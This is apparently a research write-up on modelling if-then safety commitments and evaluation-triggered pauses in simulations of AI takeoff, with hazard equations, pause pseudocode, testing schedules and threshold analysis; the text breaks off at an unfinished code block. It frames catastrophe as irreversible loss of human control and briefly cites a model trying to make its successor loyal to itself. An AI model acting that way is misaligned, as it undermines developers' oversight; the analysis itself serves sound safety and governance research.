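# Modelling evaluation-triggered pauses in simulations of AI takeoff

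## If-then commitments and takeoff simulations

Several AI developers have published safety policies containing if-then commitments, which are promises to hold a model back if tests show that it has a dangerous ability and the protections against that ability aren't ready. These commitments would matter most during AI *takeoff*, the period in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces better AI systems, and progress accelerates as a result. Forecasters build computer simulations of takeoff, but these can easily leave the commitments out. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI that a company would choose over the best human research team in the world, will probably arrive in 2027. They assumed that nobody deliberately slows development down by much. A modeller who wants to drop that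 assumption has to specify what would start a slowdown, what would stop while it lasted, and what would end it, much of which if-then commitments already describe in words.

### The commitment

An *if-then commitment* requires safeguards Y to be in place if an AI model has capability X. If the safeguards can't be ready in time, the developer delays releasing the model, developing it, or both. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. He calls capability X a "tripwire". Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about AI can accept the same commitment, since those who expect the capability soon get real protections and those who think it will never come expect to have to do little beyond testing for it.

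Karnofsky's worked example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The tripwire is a model's ability to coach a malicious amateur well enough to have a substantial chance, say more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The amateur has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A developer with such a model needs two safeguards. It must offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting such advice. It must also store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), since anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes it refuse. If the developer can't do both, it should not release the model, or even keep it, until it can. Karnofsky thinks the developer would probably have to pause further development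 once there were warning signs that its models were approaching the tripwire.

The warning signs come from evaluations that developers run, most of which are far easier than the task people fear. In 2024, a typical evaluation tested whether a model could answer questions about chemistry or biology. A model that did badly was clearly far from being able to coach someone through making a weapon, but one that did well was not necessarily close. Developers can allow for this with a buffer, requiring safeguards when test results suggest that a model is near the tripwire, before it has clearly crossed it.

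Tests can also be wrong in two ways. A *missed alarm* is a test that fails to detect a crossing. This could happen if the testers got less out of the model than someone else would with better prompts, further training or more tools. A *false alarm* is a test that shows a crossing that hasn't happened, for instance because the model had memorised similar questions but couldn't do the real task. A wider buffer gives some protection against missed alarms, but it also means stopping earlier than the danger requires.

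Not every worrying ability deserves a tripwire. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, lists five criteria for a good one:

- There is a plausible account of how the ability would endanger society.
- Bringing the danger down to a low level could take difficult safeguards. If cheap ones would do, developers can simply add them early.
- Without those safeguards the damage could be enormous: a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion.
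- The description is precise enough to guide the design of a "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could in principle run and base decisions on. One example is having the model walk an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making such a weapon.
- The ability might emerge relatively soon.

The damage criterion rules out many capabilities because the damage has to stay high after society has reacted. According to Karnofsky, AI that was very good at fraud might not meet it, since banks would invest in better detection after the first incidents.

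Six candidate tripwires remain. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks, one concerns mass persuasion, and the last is the ability to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. The last suits a takeoff simulation best because the simulation already measures roughly that ability. A weapons tripwire is harder to model because the modeller has to guess how good at biology an AI will be when it reaches a given level of skill at AI research, and such estimates are very rough.

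### A pause written as a procedure

Karnofsky's example concentrates on when to stop. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), had already described a whole cycle for developers at the frontier, meaning those whose models are about as capable as any in existence, or more so. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and releasing similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and publishes no related research.
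3. Other developers receive notice of the failure and pause the same kinds of work on their own similar models.
4. During the pause the developer contains the model, works out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds controls on its use.
5. Work resumes only when the model and its safeguards reach certain safety thresholds.

These steps are already close to being a program. The failed test in step 2 is the *trigger*, the condition that starts a pause. Alaga and Schuett regard it as one of the main differences between their scheme and a general moratorium on frontier AI. A developer who fixes one model, resumes, and then trains a stronger model that fails has to pause again. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting a higher bar for resuming than the one that triggered the pause, perhaps with harder and more varied tests.

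The scheme lacks numbers. Alaga and Schuett want the danger threshold to be very high, because a pause is so intrusive, but they also want it to catch every truly dangerous model. They don't specify how to balance those aims or which models count as "similar". A policy paper can leave these questions open, but a modeller has to answer them before running a simulation, and the forecast will depend partly on the answers.

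The effect of a pause will also depend on which developers comply. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a pausing scheme, from purely voluntary pauses under public pressure to pauses required by law, and they think a single auditor shared by several developers is especially promising. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93 percent agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but survey answers don't commit any developer to pausing. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment allows early voluntary commitments to include an escape clause, which lets a developer stop complying if a rival that has made no such commitment is close to building more capable models. A simulation would have to check for this condition as well, because it can cancel the pause.

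### What a takeoff simulation tracks

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group to which Lifland belongs, shows how these simulations work. Its inputs include the computing power ("compute") and the human researchers that a leading AI company will have over time. Its main output is how AI's ability to automate and accelerate AI research changes over time. The model includes a feedback loop in which more capable AI speeds up research, which brings more capable AI sooner.

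The first stage is coding. As AI takes over more of it, the company can set up experiments faster. This stage ends with the *Automated Coder*, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than do without AI for coding. In the second stage, AI gets better at "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results, until it matches the top human researcher. After that, AI can do all the research itself. Throughout takeoff, AI's ability to speed up its own development is limited because experiments need compute, which more AI coders don't provide, and because new ideas get harder to find. If AI's research taste improves fast enough to more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas, each doubling of ability takes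 less time than the one before. If it doesn't, takeoff can stall until the company has more compute.

Nobody knows which of these will happen, so modellers run the simulation many times with different settings and look at the spread of dates. In December 2025 Lifland, after adjusting the results by judgement, gave a 30 percent chance that getting from Automated Coder to superintelligence would take less than a year, and a 60 percent chance that it would take less than three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that data support only some of the settings and that the rest are intuitive guesses. According to *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, changing just one setting could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

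The pace of AI progress has also surprised the modellers. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues concluded from newer METR estimates that AI was already progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that much acceleration by November at under 4 percent.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden start their simulation at a different point, once AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast. They assume that half of recent progress came from compute and half from better software.

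A simulation that produces only dates can show how long a pause delays a milestone, but not whether the delay makes anyone safer. To show that, it must also model danger, as Gan (2026) does in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In Gan's model, a company divides its growing compute among paying customers, capability research and safety research. Takeoff runs from the Automated Coder to *top-expert-dominating AI*, which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months. Capability rises slowly for about a year, and the company covers the upper half of the range in the last three months.

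Gan models the danger as a *hazard*, the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A hazard of 1 percent a month gives about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe over a year. The total is slightly less than 12 percent because later months count only if the earlier ones passed safely. In Gan's full-speed scenario, the hazard starts at about half a percent a month and ends high enough that a month at that level would carry a 70 percent chance of catastrophe.

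Gan took the 18 months, and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe over the whole of takeoff, from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which gives the figures as illustrations, not measurements. Gan also cites much lower estimates of the danger, from surveys in which the median AI researcher puts it at 5 to 10 percent.

### Fixed delays and state-dependent rules

The simplest way to model a pause in a forecast is to add six months to the forecast date. Every run then ends six months later, so the spread between fast and slow runs does not change. A *state-dependent rule* instead responds to conditions inside the simulation, such as the AI's capability or the level of hazard.

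A driver crossing a desert in an unfamiliar car could plan to stop for fuel at noon for ten minutes, or to stop when the fuel light comes on and leave when the tank is full. If the car uses fuel at the expected rate, the two plans may lead to similar stops. If it uses twice as much, a driver following the noon plan may run out before noon, and if it uses half as much, that driver will stop with plenty left. A driver following the fuel light will stop at a different time in each case, but always with the same amount of fuel left. Unlike the noon plan, though, this one depends on the light working.

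Nobody knows how fast takeoff will be, so a pause set for a fixed date could begin at very different levels of capability. If a government sets a pause for month 15, capability in Gan's 18-month scenario is about halfway up the range when the pause begins. If the overall speed of research in Gan's formulas is lowered so that takeoff lasts 36 months, capability has covered only about 8 percent of the range by month 15. A rule to pause at the halfway point takes effect at about month 15 in the fast case and about month 32 in the slow one.

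Whether a pause helps or hurts can depend on when it starts. Gan considers a 12-month pause in which safety research achieves nothing. An early pause still lowers the risk somewhat, because compute keeps growing while the company waits, and the company then gets through the later, more dangerous levels in less time. A late pause raises the risk because it leaves a dangerous model in use for an extra year. The effect changes from lowering the risk to raising it at month 12.8 of an 18-month takeoff and at month 30.0 of a 36-month one, so a pause scheduled for month 15 would raise the risk in the first and lower it in the second.

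Some proposals fall between a pause on a fixed date and a pause set off by a trigger. The AI Futures Project considers a constant limit on the share of compute that goes into capability research, but objects that most of the resulting delay would come early, when AI is still fairly weak. It would rather slow down late, when haste is more dangerous and AI systems can help more with safety. It also suggests letting companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Although the nine months are fixed, this rule is more restrictive when takeoff is fast, since a nine-month-old model is then much further behind the newest one. Its preferred long-run option is a cap on risk, with outside assessors estimating the danger at each company. It concedes that this would depend heavily on the assessors' judgement, and that companies would put pressure on them.

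State-dependent rules have a disadvantage compared with fixed delays: nobody knows in advance how long the stop will last. In Gan's scenario, a cap on monthly hazard delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

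## Writing a pause into a simulation

Gan's model is convenient for simulating a pause. It tracks capability, safety research and danger with four short equations, and capability growth at full speed has an exact formula that anyone can check on a calculator. The model contains no capability tests, and its pauses start in months that Gan chose in advance, so a modeller who wants a test result to trigger the pause has to add that mechanism.

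### The equations

Time, t, runs in months from the arrival of the Automated Coder. The first equation describes the company's compute, K, which grows at a steady rate G from its starting level K₀:

```
K = K₀ · e^(G·t)
```

Compute doubles every six months in Gan's scenario, so it is eight times as large by month 18. The company divides it into three shares that add up to one: i for customers, x for capability research and s for safety research.

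Capability, F, runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI. The second equation gives the capability gained per month:

```
dF/dt = φ(F) · (x·K)^ε
```

Here x·K is the compute used for capability research, and ε measures how strongly research speeds up as that compute grows. Gan sets ε to one half, so four times the compute only doubles the speed. The function φ(F) is the productivity of research assisted by AI of capability F. Gan uses φ(F) = θ·10^F, where θ sets the overall speed. With the same compute, research is therefore ten times as fast at the end of takeoff as at the start. Compute also grows, so at full speed the pace of research rises 28-fold over the 18 months.

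*Safety knowledge*, S, is the accumulated result of safety research:

```
dS/dt = σ · y(s),   with y(s) = 0.5 + 0.5 · √(s / 0.05)
```

The constant σ is the knowledge gained per month when safety research gets its usual 5 percent of compute. The multiplier y(s) adjusts this rate for other shares. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, because a company also learns by studying the models it already runs. The other half depends on dedicated compute, with diminishing returns. Putting all compute into safety research makes learning only 2.7 times as fast.

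The last equation gives the monthly hazard, λ:

```
λ = [h(F) + k(F) · dF/dt] · e^(−S)
```

The first term, h(F), is the *state hazard*, which comes from having a model of capability F in use and builds up with every month of use. The second is the *step hazard*, which comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It builds up with capability gained, so a company that progresses at half the speed has half the step hazard each month but takes twice as many months to reach the same capability. Every 0.69 units of safety knowledge halve both hazards, for the current model and all later ones. The cumulative hazard H is the sum of λ over the months, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

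### Where the numbers come from

In the table, "judgement" marks inputs taken from the AI Futures Project's illustrative figures, "assumption" marks Gan's own choices, and "fitted" marks values Gan calculated to make the model reproduce the judgements.

| Quantity | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff at full speed | 18 months | Judgement |
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75 percent | Judgement |
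| Chance of catastrophe with a cap on risk | about 40 percent | Judgement |
| Time for a rival to catch a halted leader | about 12 months | Judgement |
| Number of frontier companies | 3 | Judgement |
| Doubling time of compute | 6 months | Assumption |
| Response of research to compute, ε | 0.5 | Assumption |
| Gain in research productivity over takeoff | 10 times | Assumption |
| Shares for research, safety and customers | 50, 5 and 45 percent | Assumption |
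| Form of the safety multiplier y(s) | as above | Assumption |
| State and step hazard at full speed | equal | Assumption |
| Share of full-speed hazard above capability 0.5 | three quarters | Assumption |
| Speed constant θ (with K₀ = 1) | 0.0175 | Fitted |
| Hazard scale | 0.381 | Fitted |
| Safety yield σ | 0.086 per month | Fitted |

To get h and k, Gan works backwards from the hazard that the full-speed company should face. Per unit of capability, that hazard is 0.381 · 9^F, so it grows ninefold over takeoff. Half belongs to each kind. Gan then cancels out the safety knowledge that the full-speed company would have by that point:

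```
k(F) = 0.5 · 0.381 · 9^F · e^(σ·t(F))
h(F) = k(F) · f(F)
```

In these formulas, t(F) is the month in which the full-speed company reaches capability F, and f(F) is how fast its capability is growing at that moment.

The safety yield deserves more suspicion than the other fitted values. The AI Futures Project guessed that its cap on risk would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 40 percent. Gan treats that cap as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, with safety research at its usual share and compute held constant, and solves for the σ that gives 40 percent. The resulting value means that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. A cap on risk and a pause at the start are different policies, and Gan calls the substitution a modelling assumption. So if a simulation built on these numbers shows that pausing makes takeoff much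 safer, part of that result comes from a guess about how much a year of safety work reduces risk.

The growth of compute is easier to compare with data. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute grows fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic's spending therefore doubles every six months and OpenAI's about every seven and a half. But compute grows faster than spending if each dollar buys more of it every year.

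The 18-month figure is also uncertain. Gan notes that the median forecasts published with the AI Futures Model for this stretch range from 9 to 18 months, with a one-in-ten chance of more than 3.6 years in the fastest forecast and of more than 15.5 years in the slowest.

### Adding the switch

With the research share held at one half, the capability equation has an exact solution, the *full-speed path*. With Gan's numbers it simplifies to:

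```
F(t) = −log₁₀[1 − 0.9 · (2^(t/12) − 1) / (2^1.5 − 1)]
```

Research speed scales with the square root of compute. Compute doubles every six months, so its square root doubles every twelve, which gives the term 2^(t/12). At month 18 the bracket equals 0.1, so F equals 1.

Simulating a pause requires a variable for the mode (running or paused), a testing schedule, a trigger and a *resumption condition*, which ends the pause. The following procedure extends Gan's model, but Gan has not used it. Its threshold of 0.5 is only an example.

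```
mode = RUNNING
threshold = 0.5

for each small time step dt:
    if mode is RUNNING and a test is due:
        if test(F) >= threshold:
            mode = PAUSED
    else if mode is PAUSED and resumption condition holds:
        mode = RUNNING
        threshold = next level above F

    if mode is RUNNING:  x = 0.50,  s = 0.05,  U = F
    if mode is PAUSED:   x = 0,     s = 0.55,  U = model left in use

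    gain = φ(F) · (x·K)^ε · dt
    H = H + [h(U)·dt + k(F)·gain] · e^(−S)
    F = F + gain
    S = S + σ · y(s) · dt
    K = K · e^(G·dt)
    stop when F >= 1
```

U is the capability of the strongest model in use, which can be lower than F if the company withdraws its newest model. The line that raises the threshold is easy to forget, but without it capability would still be above 0.5 when work resumed, and the next test would stop work again. A series of rising thresholds also fits the repeated pauses in Alaga and Schuett's scheme.

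For now, test(F) returns the true capability. Real tests make errors, and they don't produce a number between 0 and 1. The AI Futures Project suggests measuring capability with a single index that combines many benchmarks, some of them private so that companies can't train for them. A modeller would then have to decide which score on the index corresponds to 0.5.

The time steps have to be much shorter than the gap between tests. Gan's main simulations use steps of a hundredth of a month, about seven hours.

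### How often to test

Suppose a company tests its models every three months. At month 12 capability is 0.29, far below the threshold of 0.5. At month 15 it is 0.49, so the model just passes, and it crosses the threshold two or three days later. The next test is due at month 18, when capability is 1.0 and takeoff is over. The company has kept its promise without ever pausing, although about three quarters of the full-speed hazard accumulated between the last two tests.

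With monthly tests, the company detects the crossing at month 16, when capability is 0.60. The *detection lag* is about four weeks, or 0.10 on the capability scale.

The late pause under the three-month schedule was partly bad luck. If every test had come a week later, the test just after month 15 would have given 0.51 and the pause would have started almost on time. The table below therefore covers the worst case, in which a model passes a test and crosses the threshold immediately afterwards. The second column shows how far capability could get before the next test, and the third shows how low the trigger would have to be to guarantee a pause by 0.5. Both are calculated from the full-speed path.

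| Time between tests | Capability when the pause starts, at worst | Trigger that guarantees a pause by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 1 month | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 2 months | 0.76 | 0.35 |
| 3 months | 1.0 (takeoff over) | 0.30 |

Delays in reporting have the same effect as longer gaps between evaluations. If the month-16 result takes a month to reach someone who can stop the training, capability will have reached 0.75 by then.

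Testing at fixed time intervals works worst when takeoff is fast, which is also when the company has the least time to correct a mistake. If takeoff lasts 36 months, tests every three months detect the crossing at month 33, when capability is 0.58. Testing each time the company's compute doubles doesn't help, because at full speed those tests fall at months 6, 12 and 18, when capability is 0.10, 0.29 and 1.0. Compute grows at a constant rate, while capability accelerates mostly near the end. A better schedule would shorten the time between tests as capability rises faster. For instance, the company could forecast capability from recent results and test again before it could have risen by more than 0.05.

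### What a halt switches off

For the company that pauses at month 16, the hazard just before the pause is 17.5 percent a month, half from the step hazard and half from the state hazard. Halting training sets x to zero, so capability stops rising and the step hazard disappears. The state hazard of 8.8 percent a month remains, because customers and staff are still using the model that failed the test.

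How quickly the remaining state hazard falls depends on how the freed compute is used. In one version of a pause that Gan studies, all compute goes to customers and safety research continues at half its usual speed, so the hazard would take 16 months to halve. In another, the research share of compute moves to safety, which makes learning 2.16 times as fast as usual, and the hazard halves in less than four months. The pseudocode uses the second version. Whether either pause lowers the total risk depends on how much hazard still lies ahead.

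Halting deployment as well affects U. If the company goes back to the model that passed at month 15, the hazard drops from 8.8 to 4.7 percent a month, and going back to the model from month 12 would bring it down to 1.3 percent. These figures assume that nobody steals the withdrawn model and that the company doesn't quietly keep using it. Withdrawal is the natural response to some test results. The AI Futures Project argues that a company that caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself would want to take the model out of use until the company had good protections, and not only to slow down.

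Banning public release while training continues would do much less. Capability would keep rising, so the step hazard would remain, and the company's own researchers would go on using the newest model. A company could in principle stop using a new model internally while it trains the next one, but then the new model wouldn't help with research. A simulation of that policy should calculate research productivity from U instead of F.

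### What keeps moving

Compute keeps growing during a pause, so a company that pauses for 12 months ends up with four times as much and restarts research at twice its old speed. For the company that paused at month 16, the rest of takeoff would have taken two months at full speed without the pause, but takes only one after it. A monthly test that comes a month after the restart would measure capability at 0.98, so a testing schedule that was adequate before the pause is now too infrequent.

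AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether a lab that stops large training runs and later resumes will return to its old rate of progress or catch up to where it would have been. In Gan's equations, the lab partly catches up, and how much depends on when it pauses. A 12-month pause at the start of takeoff delays the end by only 5.2 months, because the lab has the whole takeoff in which to use the extra compute. The same pause at month 16 delays the end by 11 months. The lab can also choose not to catch up. If it restarts with an eighth of its compute in capability research instead of half, its capabilities grow at exactly the pace they would have without the pause, and the rest of the compute is free for safety work or customers.

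All of this assumes that investors keep paying for new data centres while the best use of those centres is forbidden. Gan lists the fixed growth of compute among the model's limitations.

Safety research can also raise capability. In one variant of the model, a fifth of safety compute also counts as capability research, the proportion the AI Futures Project assumes for its own proposals. If a company in that variant stops capability research and moves the compute to safety, capability keeps rising at 46 percent of its speed without the pause. For the company that paused at month 16, takeoff would finish four months into the pause. The pseudocode would not detect this because it tests only in running mode, so a modeller who includes the spillover should keep testing during pauses. Sending all compute to customers avoids the problem, although the AI Futures Project warns that companies could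 still generate training data in advance and that human engineers would keep making models cheaper to run.

Better algorithms are harder to place because Gan's capability equation has no separate term for them, so setting x to zero stops them along with everything else. In practice, researchers can still develop ideas and run small experiments while large training runs are paused. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the usual measure of such gains, *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the improvement in efficiency. A modeller can multiply K by the same improvement and let efficiency keep growing during a pause. If efficiency grew fourfold in a year, alongside a fourfold rise in compute, research would restart at four times its old speed instead of twice. The modeller would also need to refit the speed constant θ, since the 18 months already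 include progress in algorithms.

The evidence on how much algorithms would improve during a pause is mixed. *Catch-up progress* is the yearly fall in the cost of matching a capability that some model already has. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates a 16- to 60-fold fall per year for models from 2023 to 2025, but developers may have tuned later models to the benchmarks, which would inflate the figure. Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in training two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each innovation. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

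*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to expect a larger slowdown. Most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 may come from the move to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The benefits of both changes grow with scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) analyzes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, capability eventually levels off if compute stops growing.

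These results conflict less than they seem to, because Barnett looked at what it takes to develop an innovation, while the other two works are about how much one improves models at a given scale. If both are right, ideas would keep accumulating during a halt to large training runs, but eventually they would do little to improve models until the large runs resumed. In a long pause, the multiplier would then matter mostly at the restart.

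### When someone else crosses the threshold

Some critics think a failed test may come too late to matter. Even if the company that failed it stops, other developers will find better algorithms or hobbyists will improve public models, and somebody will soon reach the same capability with less compute. Defenders of conditional pauses answer that the trigger can include a margin for this. They would also keep testing the strongest models everywhere during the pause, tighten the limits when one gets close to the threshold, and withdraw released models if people push them over it. Withdrawal would require developers to keep weights unpublished, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. Defenders also point out that algorithms would keep improving during an unconditional pause. The critics' best response is that an unconditional pause can start much earlier and so leaves more room for surprises.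 They also ask how anyone can be sure that a test with a proper margin wouldn't have triggered a pause already.

Adding a rival to the simulation makes it possible to estimate how much time the margin has to cover. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that progresses through its own research and through what it picks up from the leader. The second source closes 10.6 percent of the gap between them each month and at first provides 81 percent of the follower's progress. Nobody has measured that share. It follows from the AI Futures Project's estimates of the follower's lag (four to eight months) and its catch-up time.

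If the leader pauses at month 16, that equation puts the follower at about 0.24 when the pause begins. The follower crosses 0.5 about seven months later and catches up with the leader after ten or eleven. If nothing more leaks from the leader once the pause starts, the follower needs more than 16 months to reach 0.5. In this model, the critics are right that others get there, but the leader can more than double the time it takes by maintaining security and not publishing its weights. A simulation that follows only the leader also underestimates the danger, because Gan gives the follower the same hazards at each level of capability but only half the safety learning.

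Growing compute puts the leader at a disadvantage here as well. Suppose both sides stop at the start of takeoff and the follower later breaks the agreement in secret. It needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating at once, 8.6 if it waits a year and 5.7 if it waits two, although the gap in capability is the same each time. A long pause would therefore need a testing schedule that also covers the follower, with tests becoming more frequent as the pause goes on.

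## When a pause lowers the risk of catastrophe

The threshold of 0.5 in the pseudocode was only an example. The best threshold for reducing the chance of catastrophe depends on how much the safety research done during a pause lowers the risk, compared with the state hazard of keeping the current model in use for longer. Gan combines the two effects in a formula, which implies that a 12-month pause can remove most of the risk or add to it, depending on when the pause starts and what the company does with the spare compute.

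### The value of one more month

Suppose a company pauses and then carries on exactly as it would have done, passing each level of capability at the same pace and with the same safety effort. Three quantities decide whether the pause was worthwhile:

- A, the hazard still ahead, is the cumulative hazard that the company would face from now until the end of takeoff.
- m is the safety knowledge gained in a month of pause.
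- w, the hazard of standing still, is the monthly state hazard of the model in use.

One month of pause adds about w to the cumulative hazard. It also adds m units of safety knowledge, which cuts every later hazard by roughly the fraction m and so saves m times A. The net saving per month is:

```
v = m·A − w
```

At the start of takeoff, A is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Safety research at its usual share of compute yields 0.086 units a month, and the first model's state hazard is 0.0024 a month. So v is 1.386 × 0.086 − 0.0024, or 0.117. A one-month pause then lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 72 percent.

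A longer pause has diminishing returns, because each month of research leaves less hazard for the next month to remove. For a pause of δ months, the exact change in cumulative hazard is:

```
ΔH = −v · (1 − e^(−m·δ)) / m
```

With the usual safety share, 12 months count as about 7.5. A year's pause at the start therefore removes 0.875 and leaves 0.511. This corresponds to a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, the figure Gan fitted the safety yield to reproduce.

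The fraction in the second formula is always positive, so whether a pause helps depends only on v. If the first month of a pause raises the risk, the whole pause does too, however long it lasts. This holds only if the company doesn't use its growing compute to speed up after the pause. If it did, pausing would look somewhat better than it does here.

### Where the benefit runs out

The value of a month falls throughout takeoff. Stronger models are more dangerous to keep running, so w rises. A shrinks because the company has already taken some of the dangerous steps that new knowledge could have made safer. By month 16, A has fallen by a third, to 0.91, and w has risen 37-fold, to 0.088.

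How soon v reaches zero depends on how the company uses its compute during the pause. In the two versions described earlier, all compute goes to customers or the research share moves to safety. The company could also keep safety research at its usual 5 percent and give customers the rest. The table applies the formula to a 12-month pause of each kind. Without a pause, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent.

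| Capability when the pause starts | Month | All compute to customers | Usual safety share | Research compute to safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 57% | 40% | 15% |
| 0.3 | 12.1 | 65% | 52% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 15.1 | 77% | 67% | 51% |
| 0.6 | 16.0 | 84% | 77% | 63% |
| 0.8 | 17.3 | 96% | 94% | 87% |

Gan finds that v turns negative at month 14.8 if customers get everything, at month 15.9 with the usual safety share, and at month 16.7 if the research compute goes to safety. A trigger needs a level of capability instead of a month. On the full-speed path, the three changes of sign come at capabilities of about 0.47, 0.58 and 0.70. They solve this equation, in which f(F) is the pace at which the full-speed company passes capability F:

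```
m · (9 − 9^F) / ln 9 = 0.5 · 9^F · f(F)
```

The left side is m·A and the right side is w, both divided by the hazard scale of 0.381.

A pause that starts at one of these break-even levels doesn't change the risk of catastrophe, and one that starts later increases it. The trigger has to be set lower than the break-even level to allow for the detection lag. With monthly tests, it would have to be no higher than 0.40, 0.48 or 0.56, depending on the version, to guarantee that the pause starts before break-even. The example threshold of 0.5 is too high in two of the three versions. In the run with monthly tests described earlier, the pause began at a capability of 0.60, where it helps only if the research compute goes to safety.

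Within the scenario, the table supports the lowest possible threshold, since no start does better than month 0. But a pause triggered at capability 0 is hardly an if-then commitment, because it would begin as soon as the Automated Coder arrived, whatever the tests showed about danger.

### The case for a later threshold

Two doubtful assumptions in Gan's scenario favour the early start. The first is that safety research is equally productive throughout takeoff. Stronger models can do more of that research themselves, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that today's models already make it far more productive than it was a few years ago. The second is that what researchers learn on weak models works just as well on strong ones. A technique that keeps a weak model honest may fail on a strong one that understands the technique.

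Gan relaxes the two assumptions separately and then together. The pause lasts 12 months, during which the research compute goes to safety. The last two columns show how many percentage points the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent.

| Productivity of safety research at the end of takeoff | Knowledge that survives takeoff | Best start | Fall if the pause starts at month 0 | Fall at the best start |
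|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | Month 0 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Three times as high | All | Month 0 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Same as at the start | Half | Month 2.1 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Three times as high | Half | Month 9.2 | 44.8 | 47.9 |

Tripling the productivity of research doesn't change the best time to start a pause, because a pause at month 0 already removes 89 percent of all later hazard if the knowledge lasts. Waiting for better research could remove only part of the remaining 11 percent, and the company would go through the first part of takeoff without the extra protection. If half the knowledge fades, the early pause removes only about two thirds of the hazard at the end of takeoff, where most of the danger is, so there is more to gain from waiting.

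Even then the gain is small. The best start in the last row is month 9.2, when capability is only 0.18, and it is 3.1 percentage points better than starting at month 0. So the two standard reasons for a late pause, at the strength Gan gives them, support a threshold of roughly 0.2, not one near 0.5, let alone near the end of takeoff.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He recommends moving quickly to AGI (artificial general intelligence, which he defines loosely) and then pausing briefly before deploying it widely. He expects a "safety windfall" once AGI exists, because researchers can then examine the actual system, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities for safety work. In his main example, safety work reduces the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months after AGI exists,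 25 percent a year for the following year, and between 2 and 10 percent a year after that.

The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show how strongly fast safety progress after AGI favours a late pause. In one case, AGI is five years away, the initial risk is 20 percent, and the decision-maker can speed up development as well as pause. The best plan is to reach AGI immediately and then wait 1.3 years, until the fast safety progress ends.

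The two models differ mostly in what happens to the dangerous system during the pause. In Bostrom's model, the finished AGI waits undeployed and poses no hazard of its own. The harm from waiting is that people go on dying of other causes, at about 0.2 percent a month. In Gan's model, the system that triggered the pause stays in use, and at month 16 it poses a hazard of 8.8 percent a month.

Gan's equations can represent something closer to Bostrom's pause if the company withdraws its newest model. Suppose the company pauses at month 16 and returns to its month 12 model, which lowers the hazard during the pause to 1.3 percent a month. The chance of catastrophe after a year's pause is then 68 percent instead of 84 if all compute goes to customers, and 47 percent instead of 63 if the research compute goes to safety. A threshold above the break-even point can therefore still reduce the risk,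 provided that the company withdraws the new model and researchers can study it without it escaping or being stolen.

These equations also leave out a political argument against very early thresholds. Bostrom warns that people who see a premature pause achieve nothing visible may refuse to pause later, when it would help more. If a company will realistically pause only once, a threshold of 0 could use up that chance before anyone outside the company believes in the danger. The early pause would still be better according to Gan's numbers, but the public couldn't see that.

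### What makes waiting dangerous

Older models of the same trade-off help to show which assumption does the work. The simplest is by Damon Binder. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, supposes that humanity faces a constant background risk of extinction, d, from causes such as nuclear war and bioweapons. A superintelligent system would remove that risk but might itself cause extinction when deployed, with probability p. Safety work lowers p at a rate r. If deployment happens at time t, the chance of coming through both dangers is:

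```
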